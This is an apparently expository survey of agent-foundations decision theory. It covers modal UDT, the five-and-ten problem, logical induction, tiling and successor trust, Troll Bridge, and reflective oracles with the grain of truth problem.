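The main theorem about modal UDT concerns fair problems, where provability logic can verify that the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how it decides. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* reports that for every such problem, some formula can be added to PA so that modal UDT gets the best outcome available to any agent. This is weaker than it sounds, because the formula can simply list which action leads to which outcome. The list is true, so adding it is safe, but a designer who could write it wouldn't need the agent. Adding enough iterated consistency axioms also works and gives away less of the answer, although the number required depends on the problem. The improved result is that modal UDT does at least as well as any other modal decision theory if its proof system can prove what the other theory would do and what outcome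 it would get.

Although each problem has a suitable proof system, no single system suits every problem. For any modal decision theory, there is a fair problem that gives the best outcome only to agents that choose differently from the theory. An agent that always takes a different action, without any reasoning, does better on that problem.

The theorem also doesn't cover matches against FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent does. An opponent that cooperates if and only if PA is consistent does cooperate, as CooperateBot does, but PA can't prove that it will. FairBot therefore defects against it and cooperates with CooperateBot. Two opponents that make the same move get different outcomes, so the game isn't fair in the required sense. The theorem thus has little bearing on worlds in which others decide by proving things about the agent, and those worlds were much of the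 reason for using provability logic.

### Is the fault in "if" or in self-knowledge?

One diagnosis is that the formalism uses the wrong kind of conditional. The arrow in A = 10 → U = 0 is material implication, which is true whenever its premise is false. An ordinary "if I took the ten, I would get nothing" doesn't become true just because the speaker takes the five. Benson-Tilsen states this view most clearly. Once PA proves that the agent won't take an action, every conditional about that action holds vacuously, and none reflects any relationship between the world and agents that do take it.

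The problem can arise without Löb's theorem, as a commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post showed. Suppose the world pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for action 2. The module that the agent uses to assign probabilities to statements gives 99% to both "action 1 → 1" and "action 2 → 5", so the agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are then true, the first only because the agent did not take action 1. Scoring the module on the truth of its statements would therefore reward it, even though its estimates led the agent to forgo an extra 995.

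People seem to use a better "if" than material implication, even when reasoning about things that logic rules out. Soares and Fallenstein use the example of P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most researchers believe it is false. People can describe how internet encryption would fail if P = NP were true, and that description would still seem right after someone had proved the conjecture false. Under material implication, every other description would then be equally correct.

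Modal UDT doesn't supply this better "if". Suppose three actions, High, Medium and Low, yield 3, 2 and 1, and some other agent always takes Low. If modal UDT's search for that agent's best action considers Medium before High, it picks Medium, because PA proves that the agent doesn't take Medium and therefore also proves that if the agent takes Medium, it gets 3. The search gives sound results about an agent's own options only because the agent acts on them. Researchers also hoped to recognize genuine conditionals by the length of their proofs. Slepnev objected in 2011 that one could tweak a formal system to make chosen proofs longer. The example with the consistency of PA was a counterexample to a later conjecture of this kind by Scott Garrabrant.

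The other diagnosis is that any agent that knows its own behaviour will have this problem, whatever conditional it uses. *Embedded Agency* is the best source for this diagnosis. An agent that treats itself as part of its environment can come to know what it will do, and every other action then contradicts something it knows. This causes the division by zero mentioned earlier.

An agent that is uncertain about its own action can divide by the action's probability to compute a conditional expected value, but the answer may be bad. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example that does not depend on provability. An agent is almost certain to take the worse of two actions and will take the better one only if cosmic rays hit it. Suppose the worse action is taking the five, the better one is taking the ten, and damage from the cosmic rays subtracts 20 from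 the outcome's value. Given that the agent takes the ten, it has almost certainly been hit, so the expected value is about 10 − 20 = −10. The five looks better, and the agent keeps taking it.

In 2011 another commenter proposed assuming a small chance that a random program replaces the agent. Slepnev replied that this would work in Newcomb's problem if the same replacement happened to both the agent and its simulated copy, but he thought that assumption was too strong.

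Not every deterministic agent with access to its own code faces the problem, although the second diagnosis is often stated that broadly. An agent that is still deliberating can know its code and the laws of logic without knowing what it will output, so it can compare its options without contradicting anything it has worked out. Benson-Tilsen suggests that crippling self-knowledge may be unavoidable for agents that already know everything their beliefs imply, and looks for a solution in a theory of uncertainty about logic. The chicken rule creates the same ignorance artificially by ensuring that the formal system can never rule out an action.

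Causal decision theory, the standard theory among philosophers, avoids the question. It represents the world as a graph of causes and effects, with the agent's action as one node. To evaluate taking the ten, it cuts the links from the action's causes to the action, sets the node to "ten", and works out the effects. Judea Pearl, who developed the mathematics, called this an intervention. An intervention gives an answer even if the action has probability zero. In the cosmic-ray example, the cut removes the connection between taking the ten and being damaged, so taking the ten is worth 10. An agent can therefore know exactly what it will do and still judge both bills correctly.

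This makes the Löbian choice of the five an artifact of the formalism. Interventions remove it, and so does changing the order of the proof search while leaving the world and PA the same. The need for some account of untaken actions extends beyond this formalism, since agents that use conditional probability also need one.

The causal method needs a graph with a single node for the action. An accurate description of a computer has transistors rather than such a node, and it may matter that some choices take more computation and overheat the machine. A more serious problem is that cutting the links from the action to its causes also removes the agent's connection to its copies. In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical program, causal decision theory holds fixed the probability p that the other program cooperates. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting 2p +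 1, so both programs defect and get 1 each. They were bound to make the same move, and would have gotten 2 each by cooperating. Many decision theorists accept that defecting is rational here, but Soares and Fallenstein do not.

Soares and Fallenstein would prefer to intervene on the algorithm, so that every copy changes with the agent. That requires a rule for which other programs should change, and how. This is easy for an exact copy, but harder for an opponent that matches the agent's move 80% of the time, or one that acts on a rough model of the agent that does not include its code. Proof search handles such cases only when the connection is provable. They knew of no other suitable method and were not sure that a satisfactory general one exists.

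## Replacing proof with probability

Löb's theorem is about proof, and people can prove very little of what they believe. One way to test the earlier puzzles is to keep the informal problems, give the agents probabilities instead of proofs, and see which difficulties remain.

### A system that describes its own probabilities

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász made an early attempt in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They started from Alfred Tarski's theorem that a consistent and sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a liar sentence, which is equivalent to the claim that the sentence itself is not true. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes two standard responses. The first is to define truth for each language in a richer language,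 producing a tower like the tower of proof systems for successors. The second is to let some sentences be neither true nor false, but this also leaves many harmless self-referential sentences without a truth value.

The 2013 paper gives every sentence φ a probability P(φ). The probabilities must be coherent, meaning they come from some weighting of the possible models of the language, with P(φ) the total weight of the models in which φ is true. The language also has a symbol for P, so its sentences can refer to P.

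Ideally, P would assign probability 1 to a claim about its own values exactly when the claim is true. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* shows why no P can do this. The proof uses a sentence G equivalent to "P(G) < 1". If P(G) < 1, then P must assign probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", and therefore to G, so P(G) = 1. If P(G) = 1, then P also assigns probability 1 to "P(G) < 1", so P(G) must be less than 1. Either way there is a contradiction.

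The paper therefore keeps only one direction of the requirement. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

P then assigns probability 1 to correct statements of its own values to any finite precision, but not to their exact values. Let W be equivalent to "P(W) < 0.3". If P(W) were above 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and so to W being false, which would make P(W) = 0. If P(W) were below 0.3, P would assign probability 1 to that fact and so to W, which would make P(W) = 1. So P(W) is 0.3. P assigns probability 1 to this value lying between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but probability 0.3 to it being slightly below 0.3.

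The paper uses a fixed-point theorem to show that such a P exists. Each P has a set of distributions that describe it correctly to any finite precision, and the theorem guarantees a P that belongs to its own set. The paper concludes that Tarski's result is, in a sense, an artifact of the infinite precision that complete certainty requires. "Artifact" is a fair word, because the liar paradox prevents a language from describing its own truth but causes only an infinitesimal error when the language uses probabilities.

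The fixed-point theorem doesn't provide a way to compute P. P satisfies the principle above but can't assign probability 1 to the statement that it does. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* proves the stronger result stated in its title. This is uncomfortably like the Löbian obstacle, in which a sound system can't prove its own soundness. Researchers later found a way around it by using expected values, which allow overestimates and underestimates if they balance out. For some choices of the quantities involved, a distribution can then assign probability 1 to the statement that it satisfies its own principle.

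The five-and-ten problem reappeared almost immediately. One early reader of the draft considered a choice between action B, which yields 5, and action A, which yields 10 unless a certain sentence is true. The sentence was equivalent to "my probability is below 0.1", so P assigns it probability 0.1, and A's expected payoff should be 9. But the paper's conditions also permit a P that assigns probability 1 to the agent taking B. Another reader explained that the conditions don't restrict expected payoffs conditional on an action with probability zero, so P may give A an expected payoff of 0, and the agent takes B.

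### Prices for mathematical sentences

A distribution that is coherent in this way is unrealistic in another respect. If one statement implies another, the implied statement must be at least as probable. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so a coherent reasoner has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't calculated the digit would sensibly give the claim a probability of 10%.

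A logical inductor is a market in mathematical sentences. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence that day. Anyone may buy or sell at that price. A slow deductive process outputs one theorem after another.

A trader is a rule that sets each day's purchases and sales based on the prices so far. Its trades must vary continuously with the prices, and the rule for day n must be computable in time polynomial in n. Each day, the trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of truth values that is consistent, by propositional logic, with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. A market is a logical inductor if no such trader exploits it.

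For instance, suppose that on every day n the market charged 30 cents for a share that pays $1 if the nth digit of π is a 7. A trader could sell these shares, keeping its stakes small while outcomes were unknown and selling more as earlier outcomes became known. If the digits of π behave like random ones, it would pay out on a tenth of the shares and make an average profit of 20 cents per share. Its profits would grow without limit, so in a logical inductor the day-n price of the nth share has to approach 10 cents.

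The logical induction criterion weakens a standard argument for the laws of probability, which says that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Under the criterion, the bookmaker must be able to compute its bets efficiently, and the reasoner fails only if the bookmaker can win an unlimited amount. The condition is still strong enough that the reasoner can predict theorems before they are proved. For example, if a program only ever produces outputs in a certain range, a logical inductor learns this pattern, often long before it could run the program on the inputs in question.

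The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one firm, limiting their debts and giving less weight to those further down the list. Each day it searches for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing, whatever the truth values are. Such prices exist because the trades vary continuously with the prices, and the search ends because a close approximation is enough. The algorithm would be unusable in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues note that it wastes resources and doesn't select which questions to work on, and that its guarantees either hold only in the limit or have poor bounds on how long they take.

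The market also handles self-reference. Suppose each day has a new sentence W, equivalent to "the price of W today is below 30 cents". The daily prices approach 30 cents. A trader could profit by buying just below that price and selling just above it, but a trader's rule must be continuous, so it can't switch that abruptly. This is the infinitesimal error of the 2013 paper in a form that a computer can calculate.

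Gödel's limit on self-knowledge is also less restrictive here. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the day-n price of "PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols" approaches $1 as n increases. The price of PA's consistency without any such bound stays below $1 even in the limit, because PA doesn't prove it. An agent with these beliefs can be nearly certain that it won't run into a contradiction in any period it could plan for, which is more than a proof-based agent gets from PA.

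### What self-trust guarantees

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation, describe logical inductors as placing strong trust in their own reasoning. The exact property compares the prices on day n with those on a later day f(n). Efficient rules choose a sentence φₙ, a threshold pₙ and a small margin δₙ for each day. Let Hₙ be 0 if the later price of φₙ is at most pₙ and 1 if it is at least pₙ + δₙ, with a straight line in between. Count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and write Eₙ for the expected value according to the prices on day n. Then

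Eₙ(φₙ × Hₙ) ≥ pₙ × Eₙ(Hₙ) − εₙ

where the error εₙ shrinks to zero as n grows. Suppose pₙ is 0.9 and the inductor expects Hₙ to be 0.5 on average. It then gives at least about 0.45 to φₙ being true when the later price is high. Put loosely, on learning that it will later be more than 90% sure of φₙ, the inductor would already be at least about 90% sure.

Sentences such as "my price on day f(n) will be at most 50 cents" make the sloping threshold necessary. The later price settles close to 50 cents. If it is slightly above, the sentence is false, so a sharp rule of the form "if I later give this more than 50%, it is probably true" would fail completely. With a fixed margin, a price only slightly above the threshold makes Hₙ nearly zero, so the inequality still holds.

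The property largely replaces the soundness schema that the operating system needed in the successor problem. Let φₙ be "the version running on day f(n) will leave the file intact". If the present version expects the later one to be at least 99% sure of φₙ, it can be about 99% sure as well, without knowing what the later version will do or how it will reach its conclusion. Löb's theorem doesn't interfere because this trust is approximate and stops short of certainty, so the Löbian obstacle no longer limits what the present version can believe.

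This property is not enough to justify approving a successor. It concerns the same inductor on a later day, with the same deductive process, whereas a successor might reason by a different method. Even a successor with excellent beliefs could use them to pursue a different goal.

The guarantee is also weak for a system that must never make a particular mistake. A trader that wins money from one bad price makes only a limited profit, so the criterion permits any finite number of errors, and one error is enough to overwrite the file. A property that holds eventually does not help Fallenstein's emulation, which had to get through a billion changes to itself safely.

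Estimating the value of actions the agent doesn't take is a further problem. A bet on how well an action turns out, *given* that the agent takes it, is called off if the agent does something else, so a bad estimate of that action need not cost anybody money. The agent may keep avoiding a good action because the market never corrects an estimate that is too low.

### Agents that leave their later selves alone

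In a 2025 paper, Demski and colleagues approached the successor problem by defining trust in terms of decisions. An earlier stage of an agent trusts a later one if it doesn't prefer to modify the later stage when it has the chance. This definition covers the later stage's actions as well as its beliefs.

In updateless decision theory, an agent acts as it would have wanted to commit to acting before it learned anything. In one version, UDT 1.1, the agent starts by choosing a policy that specifies a response to every possible observation. The tiling theorem for UDT 1.1 has a very short proof. Any policy that includes self-modification produces the same outward behaviour as some policy without it. If the world rewards only behaviour, the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

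Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes every decision in one enormous calculation, so it has no later decisions to trust. They want an agent that can't predict its later choices and has to rely on general facts about how it will make them, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had required.

UDT 1.0 is closer to this, since it considers one response at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and presses again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it gives probability q to pressing red on the other occasion, the expected payoff in dollars is 5q for red and 10(1 − q) for green. It presses red whenever q is above two thirds, and would then have reason to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1.

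Their most interesting theorem covers UDT 1.0 in situations without this kind of problem. The agent knows that its later self will follow the same decision rule, but not which action will result. Suppose the agent could force its later self to take some action b.

1. The world is fair, so forcing b is worth as much as leaving the later self alone and finding that it takes b anyway.
2. That is worth no more than the later self's taking the best action, whichever it is.
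3. The agent assumes that its later self, choosing by the rule, will do at least as well as the agent now expects from the best action.
4. So leaving the later self alone is worth at least as much as forcing b.

Most of the trust comes from step 3. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption behind it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The assumption plays much the same role as the soundness schema did for proof-based agents. A proof-based parent had to accept that whatever its successor proved was true, while this parent has to accept that whatever its successor chooses will be as good as the parent's present estimate of the best choice. Löb's theorem doesn't turn this assumption into a contradiction, which is real progress, but it also doesn't show why an agent with limited computing power would be justified in making it.

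The theorem also allows very little self-modification. Each change may alter only one response to one observation, and may not force further changes. Demski and colleagues expect that this restriction can be relaxed considerably, though probably not removed for agents that learn. An agent that changed itself permanently could not observe all the consequences in finite time.

Demski and colleagues present the results as sketches and say the main thing missing is a treatment of computation. The proofs nest expected values inside one another, so the agent needs a probability distribution that can describe itself. The 2013 framework would supply one, but it isn't computable. Logical induction is computable, but its early probabilities can be almost anything, which is a problem because an updateless agent is supposed to judge its policy by its earliest beliefs. Martín Soto and Demski had added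 conditions to logical induction in 2023 that allowed a version of UDT, but Demski and colleagues say it was not a very good version and did not lead to a tiling theorem. They conjecture that further conditions would lead to one, including a modification by Sam Eisenstat that reinterprets an inductor's changes in probability as ordinary learning from observations.

Replacing proof with probability therefore makes the problem of trusting successors less severe but doesn't solve it. Agents can trust themselves without contradiction, but no one has yet shown that this trust is justified for any computable agent.

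### Troll Bridge

Eisenstat also found the example that best shows that a Löbian argument still works when probability replaces proof. Demski wrote it up as a story in which an agent wants to cross a river. Wading across is worth 0 and crossing the bridge safely is worth 10. If the agent crosses the bridge for a bad reason, a troll blows it up, and that outcome is worth −10.

For an agent that relies on proof, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. This is almost the same as the example in the last section where an action yields 10 only if PA is consistent, and the same argument applies. The agent proves that the bridge will blow up if it crosses, so it doesn't cross.

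Refusing to cross is defensible here, because crossing is safe only if PA is consistent, and this agent can't prove that. An agent that uses probabilities ought to be able to take the risk. If it thinks the bridge has a 99% chance of holding, the expected utility of crossing is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8.

Suppose the agent gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and probability 0 only to what PA refutes. It follows a version of the chicken rule, under which it crosses if it gives crossing probability 0 and stays if it gives staying probability 0. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected value, conditional on taking that action, and stays if the two values are equal. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Let X be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

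1. Suppose PA proves X. The agent is then certain of X, so crossing has an expected value of −10 if it has one at all.
2. Staying is worth 0, so the agent won't cross on the strength of the expected values. If it crosses, it must have given crossing probability 0.
3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. So X is true.
4. PA can check steps 1 to 3 from the code of the agent and the troll, so it proves □X → X.
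5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. The agent values crossing at −10 and stays.

The chicken rule never applies, because it would require PA to refute a crossing that then took place, and PA proves only truths. So the agent gives up 10 points to avoid an explosion that would happen only if it crossed because of this rule. Even a penalty of a millionth of a point would make the agent refuse to cross, because it regards the explosion as certain.

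Demski compares this to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player reasons that only bad players put their queen in danger, that a bad player would botch the next few moves, and that the sacrifice would therefore fail. General experience of sacrifices is a good reason for caution, but the player is wrong to infer incompetence from the move and then reject the move because of that supposed incompetence.

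Four assumptions carry the argument over from proof to probability:

- The agent becomes certain of what it sees proved.
- It evaluates an action by conditioning on taking it.
- It has some rule that can make it act regardless of expected value, and the troll punishes that.
- It can reason about its own code and the troll's.

The version above assumes perfect knowledge of logic, which is not on the list. A commenter objected that an agent without such knowledge doesn't need a proof to cross, only a favourable estimate. That is correct until the agent finds a proof of X. For such an agent, the box in step 4 has to mean "the agent has found a proof by now", and the argument needs a bounded form of Löb's theorem, like the one Critch used for FairBot.

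Demski claims that the argument also works against a logical inductor that meets the troll repeatedly and sometimes explores at random. The troll treats exploration as a bad reason to cross. The agent may cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the Löbian proof and stops. Demski left out the proof of this version. Another commenter doubted it because the result depends on how large "sufficiently large" has to be, and suggested working through the case in which a trader with 90% of the initial wealth wants to cross. If a proof of X pushes its price straight to $1, that trader loses its influence as soon as X is proved. A variant of logical induction that limits the size of bets can block the argument, because a proof no longer forces the agent to believe X, but the agent may then doubt things it has proved.

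An agent that learns by trial and error without logical reasoning behaves differently. It may never learn to cross if the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent explores. But if it starts out optimistic enough, it crosses, gets 10 and keeps crossing, because no proof can affect its choice.

The agent also crosses if it evaluates actions differently. The causal method described in the last section sets the action to "cross" and leaves the agent's probabilities unchanged. The chicken rule hasn't applied, so the troll does nothing and crossing is worth 10. One reader pointed out that an onlooker who sees this agent step onto the bridge should infer that its reasoning has gone wrong, but the agent shouldn't use that inference to decide. The causal method still has the trouble with copies that led Soares and Fallenstein to reject it.

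The problem of judging untaken actions therefore returned when probability replaced proof. It was also more awkward, because Troll Bridge uses the chicken rule, which was meant to stop spurious proofs, to produce a new one. Random exploration, the usual way for a learning agent to find out about actions it would otherwise avoid, has the same weakness, so it is hard to dismiss the difficulty as a peculiarity of PA. A critic could still dismiss the troll as unrealistic, since few environments punish an agent for its reasons instead of its actions. Demski also allows that the problem may be too hard to solve, in which case agents would have to remain vulnerable to it.

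### FairBot with a market price

Replacing proof with probability also weakens the case for cooperation between programs, because the logical induction criterion alone doesn't seem to favor mutual cooperation over mutual defection. Suppose two programs play a prisoner's dilemma every day, and each runs a logical inductor and cooperates if the price of "my opponent cooperates today" is above 50 cents. High prices are accurate if both always cooperate, but low prices are just as accurate if both always defect, and no trader gets rich by betting against them. Löb's theorem ruled out mutual defection for FairBots that search for proofs. A proof of cooperation would raise the price here too, but the criterion only guarantees that this happens eventually, which may be too late for the days the proof was about.

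The program can also be exploited. An opponent can run the same inductor and defect exactly when the price of its own cooperation is above 50 cents. As with W, the price then stays close to the threshold. When it is above, the program cooperates and the opponent defects, so the program gets 0 and the opponent gets 3. When it is below, the program defects, the opponent cooperates, and the payoffs are reversed. No efficient trader can exploit these prices without limit, yet they are wrong about the opponent's move on every such day.

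## Players who model one another through a reflective oracle

An opponent that consults your predictor and then does the opposite is a problem for any method of prediction, not just for market prices. In matching pennies, one player (the matcher) wins when the coins agree, and the other (the evader) wins when they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) suppose that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power and that each has the other's source code. If the matcher plays heads and the evader predicts this, the evader plays tails. But if the matcher predicts that, it plays tails as well. No pair of moves is consistent with both programs predicting correctly.

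More computing power doesn't let two programs predict each other by running each other, because neither would ever finish. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether any ordinary program eventually stops. A machine with this oracle can predict ordinary programs, but it can't in general predict other machines that use the same oracle. Binmore noted in 1987 that a machine can't predict its opponents perfectly while also taking part in the game. The argument doesn't use proofs, so the difficulty isn't an artifact of provability logic.

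Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomize. But a theorist describing a game has to list the players separately from the rest of the world. Fallenstein and colleagues object that real players are ordinary physical objects, like rocks or clouds. They wanted an agent that could treat its whole environment, including other players, as one program and still work out the consequences of each of its actions.

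### The oracle and its answers

Their machines are programs that can flip coins and can query an oracle O. A query is a pair (M, p), where M is a machine and p is a rational number from 0 to 1. It asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. M may itself query O. If M always halts with output 0 or 1, a reflective oracle answers as follows:

- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1, meaning yes.
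- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, O answers 0, meaning no.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may give either answer and may randomize between them in any proportion.

Every query gets an independent answer, even if a machine has made the same query before.

A machine can use O to build a version of the liar paradox. Suppose a machine L queries O about itself with p = 0.3 and outputs the opposite of the answer. As with the sentence W in the last section, any higher or lower probability would lead to a contradiction, so L outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3, and O answers 1 with probability 0.7. A machine can estimate L's probability as closely as it likes by querying O with different values of p, but it can never confirm the exact value.

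An extended version of the rule covers machines that may run forever. Suppose M outputs 1 with probability 0.5, 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise never halts. The rule requires O to answer 1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 when p is above 0.8, and leaves its answer unconstrained in between. In effect, O can divide the missing 0.3 between the two outputs in any proportion, a freedom that matters for learning.

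### Why such an oracle exists

The definition looks circular, because O's answers depend on what the machines output and the outputs depend on O's answers. Fallenstein and colleagues show that consistent answers exist by finding a fixed point. Imagine a list that gives, for every query, the probability that O answers 1 and, for every machine, the probability that it outputs 1. The following rules determine which other lists count as revisions of it:

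1. For a query (M, p), the revised probability is 1 if M's listed probability is above p, and 0 if it is below. If the two are equal, any number from 0 to 1 is allowed.
2. For a machine, only the next step of its computation matters. If it halts, its revised probability is 1 or 0, according to its output. If it flips a coin or queries O, it can turn into either of two machines, and its revised probability is the weighted average of theirs.

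A list that is a revision of itself describes a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a list exists. The theorem requires that every list have a revision, that any average of two revisions of a list also be a revision of it, and that if a sequence of lists and a sequence of their revisions both converge, the limit of the revisions be a revision of the limit of the lists. The condition on averages holds because O can randomize its answers. If O had to answer 0 or 1 without randomizing, a mixture of the two would not be allowed, and L shows that no consistent list would exist.

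### Matching pennies, worked through

An agent choosing between action 0 and action 1 needs a model of what would happen if its output were replaced by either one. This is the causal method from the section on untaken actions, and Fallenstein and colleagues take the model as given. The agent can't simply run it, because the model may contain another agent that would do the same. Instead, the designer writes a machine E that runs the model for both actions and outputs 1 with probability

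(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2

where u(a) is the utility that results from action a, on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, this is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent makes the single query (E, 1/2) and takes whichever action O gives as the answer. It therefore always halts, so other agents can safely include it in their models.

In matching pennies, let winning be worth 1 and losing 0, and let heads be action 1. If the matcher plays heads with probability a and the evader plays heads with probability b, then the matcher's machine outputs 1 with probability b, and the evader's machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − a.

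1. If b is above one half, the matcher plays heads, so a = 1. The evader's machine then never outputs 1, so the evader plays tails and b = 0, a contradiction.
2. If b is below one half, the matcher plays tails, so a = 0. The evader then plays heads and b = 1, again a contradiction.
3. So b is exactly one half. The evader is randomizing, which O allows only if 1 − a is also one half. Hence a = b = 1/2.

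Neither player has an instruction to mix its moves. The randomness in their play comes from O's answers.

Suppose that a match on tails is worth only 0.5 to the matcher. If the evader plays heads with probability b, heads is worth b to the matcher and tails is worth 0.5(1 − b), and these are equal when b is one third. The evader therefore plays heads a third of the time, although its own payoffs haven't changed. All mixed equilibria have this odd feature, but here the evader's probability comes from the oracle O, which has to answer the evader's query with a probability that depends on the matcher's payoffs.

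Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in games with any number of players, the players' move probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if O is reflective on the queries they make. For every Nash equilibrium of such a game, there is a reflective oracle under which the players follow it.

They also prove a converse for finite sets of queries whose machines query O only about each other and only a limited number of times. Finding consistent answers for such a set amounts to finding an equilibrium of a game they construct. With n queries and at most B calls per machine, the game has n(2B + 1) players. For the liar machine L, it has three. The first player's move represents O's answer. The second has to match the first player's probability to provide an independent call, and the third keeps the match exact by playing a variant of matching pennies against the second.

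In the prisoner's dilemma, these agents defect even against exact copies of themselves, as causal decision theory recommends. The oracle lets them model one another without an infinite regress, but it does not produce the cooperation that FairBot achieves through proofs.

### The grain of truth problem

So far, each agent's model of the world has contained the other agents' actual programs, but a player usually has to learn how its opponents behave. In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever and always choose a best response to their current beliefs. They showed that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs give positive probability, a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others use.

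The condition is hard to meet because the other players are also learning and choosing best responses. Meeting it requires a set of strategies that contains the best responses of players who are uncertain which strategies in the set they face. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy in the set cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. One strategy has no fixed round, so it defects only after the opponent does. A player who faces an unknown strategy from the set should cooperate until the opponent seems likely to defect soon and then defect forever, which is also a strategy in the set. If the set also includes tit for tat, it no longer contains the best response.

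Larger sets usually fail because a Bayesian learner has to be more powerful than anything it learns about. The best-known case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, which considers every computable environment and gives more weight to simpler ones. AIXI itself isn't computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain another AIXI. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, thought this a fundamental flaw, since the real world contains equally powerful systems.

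Leike and colleagues replace ordinary programs with machines that can query one fixed reflective oracle O. A Bayesian learner has two jobs, and O makes both possible for such a machine:

- It has to average the predictions of all the machines. Normally it can't, because some of them run forever and it can't tell which. With O, it can find each machine's output probabilities to any precision by repeatedly halving the range, and O fills in the missing probability for machines that don't halt.
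- It has to choose the best action. It can estimate the value of each action closely, but no finite calculation will reveal an exact tie. One query to O, of the kind used in matching pennies, selects a best action whether or not there is a tie.

The learner is then a machine that queries O, so it belongs to the set it is learning about, which also contains every computable strategy. The Alignment Forum post *Attacking the grain of truth problem* called this the most serious attempt to date and a clear demonstration that the problem is not inherently unsolvable. It also argued that without a solution, it seems impossible to prove reasonable guarantees for AI systems that infer people's goals from their behaviour.

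### What can be computed and what converges

No reflective oracle is computable. If one were, a machine could calculate the oracle's answer about the machine's own output without making a query, and then output the opposite. But Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the right answer probabilities, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is.

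Their program orders all possible queries. At stage k, it assigns answer probabilities to the first k queries in multiples of 2⁻ᵏ and checks for contradictions by running the machines for k steps. It then looks for a consistent refinement at the next stage and backtracks if there is none. Each stage has finitely many possibilities, so the search eventually settles on one oracle. There are already about 10³⁰ possible assignments at stage 10, so the program shows only that the oracle is closer to being computable than the first existence proof suggested.

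MIRI announced the 2016 paper as the solution to a longstanding open problem in game theory. But in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2024), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues write that the earlier paper neither correctly formulated nor fully proved a solution to the problem as Kalai and Lehrer had posed it, and they supply one. Those colleagues include Leike and Taylor, who also co-wrote the 2016 paper. In his post *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, which links to the version posted in 2025, Cole Wyeth describes the newer paper as in effect a journal version of the 2016 paper, and says the newer one had not yet passed peer review.

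The table lists the main results for computable games. An approximate best response is one whose payoff is within any chosen margin ε of the best achievable payoff.

| What the players know | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's strategies | Best response | Nash equilibrium, even in situations that never come up |
| A repeated game, but not the others' strategies | Best response to beliefs that cover every strategy in the set | With probability 1, play eventually resembles an approximate Nash equilibrium |
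| Neither the game nor that there are other players | Thompson sampling | The probability that each plays an approximate best response tends to 1 |

The players' strategies can be limit-computable, because the oracle can be. None of these theorems puts a bound on how long convergence takes.

Thompson sampling appears in the last row because purely Bayesian players can get stuck when they don't know the game. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the evader always plays heads, so the matcher wins two thirds of the rounds. The matcher would win every round by always playing heads, but it starts out nearly certain that any departure from its pattern leads to zero reward forever. The evader has a similar belief about its own pattern. Neither ever experiments, so neither learns that it is wrong, even though its initial beliefs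 contain a grain of truth.

A Thompson sampler draws one possible environment at random from its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were real, and then draws again. This makes it explore enough to learn, but according to *Attacking the grain of truth problem*, it sacrifices many of these periods before it converges.

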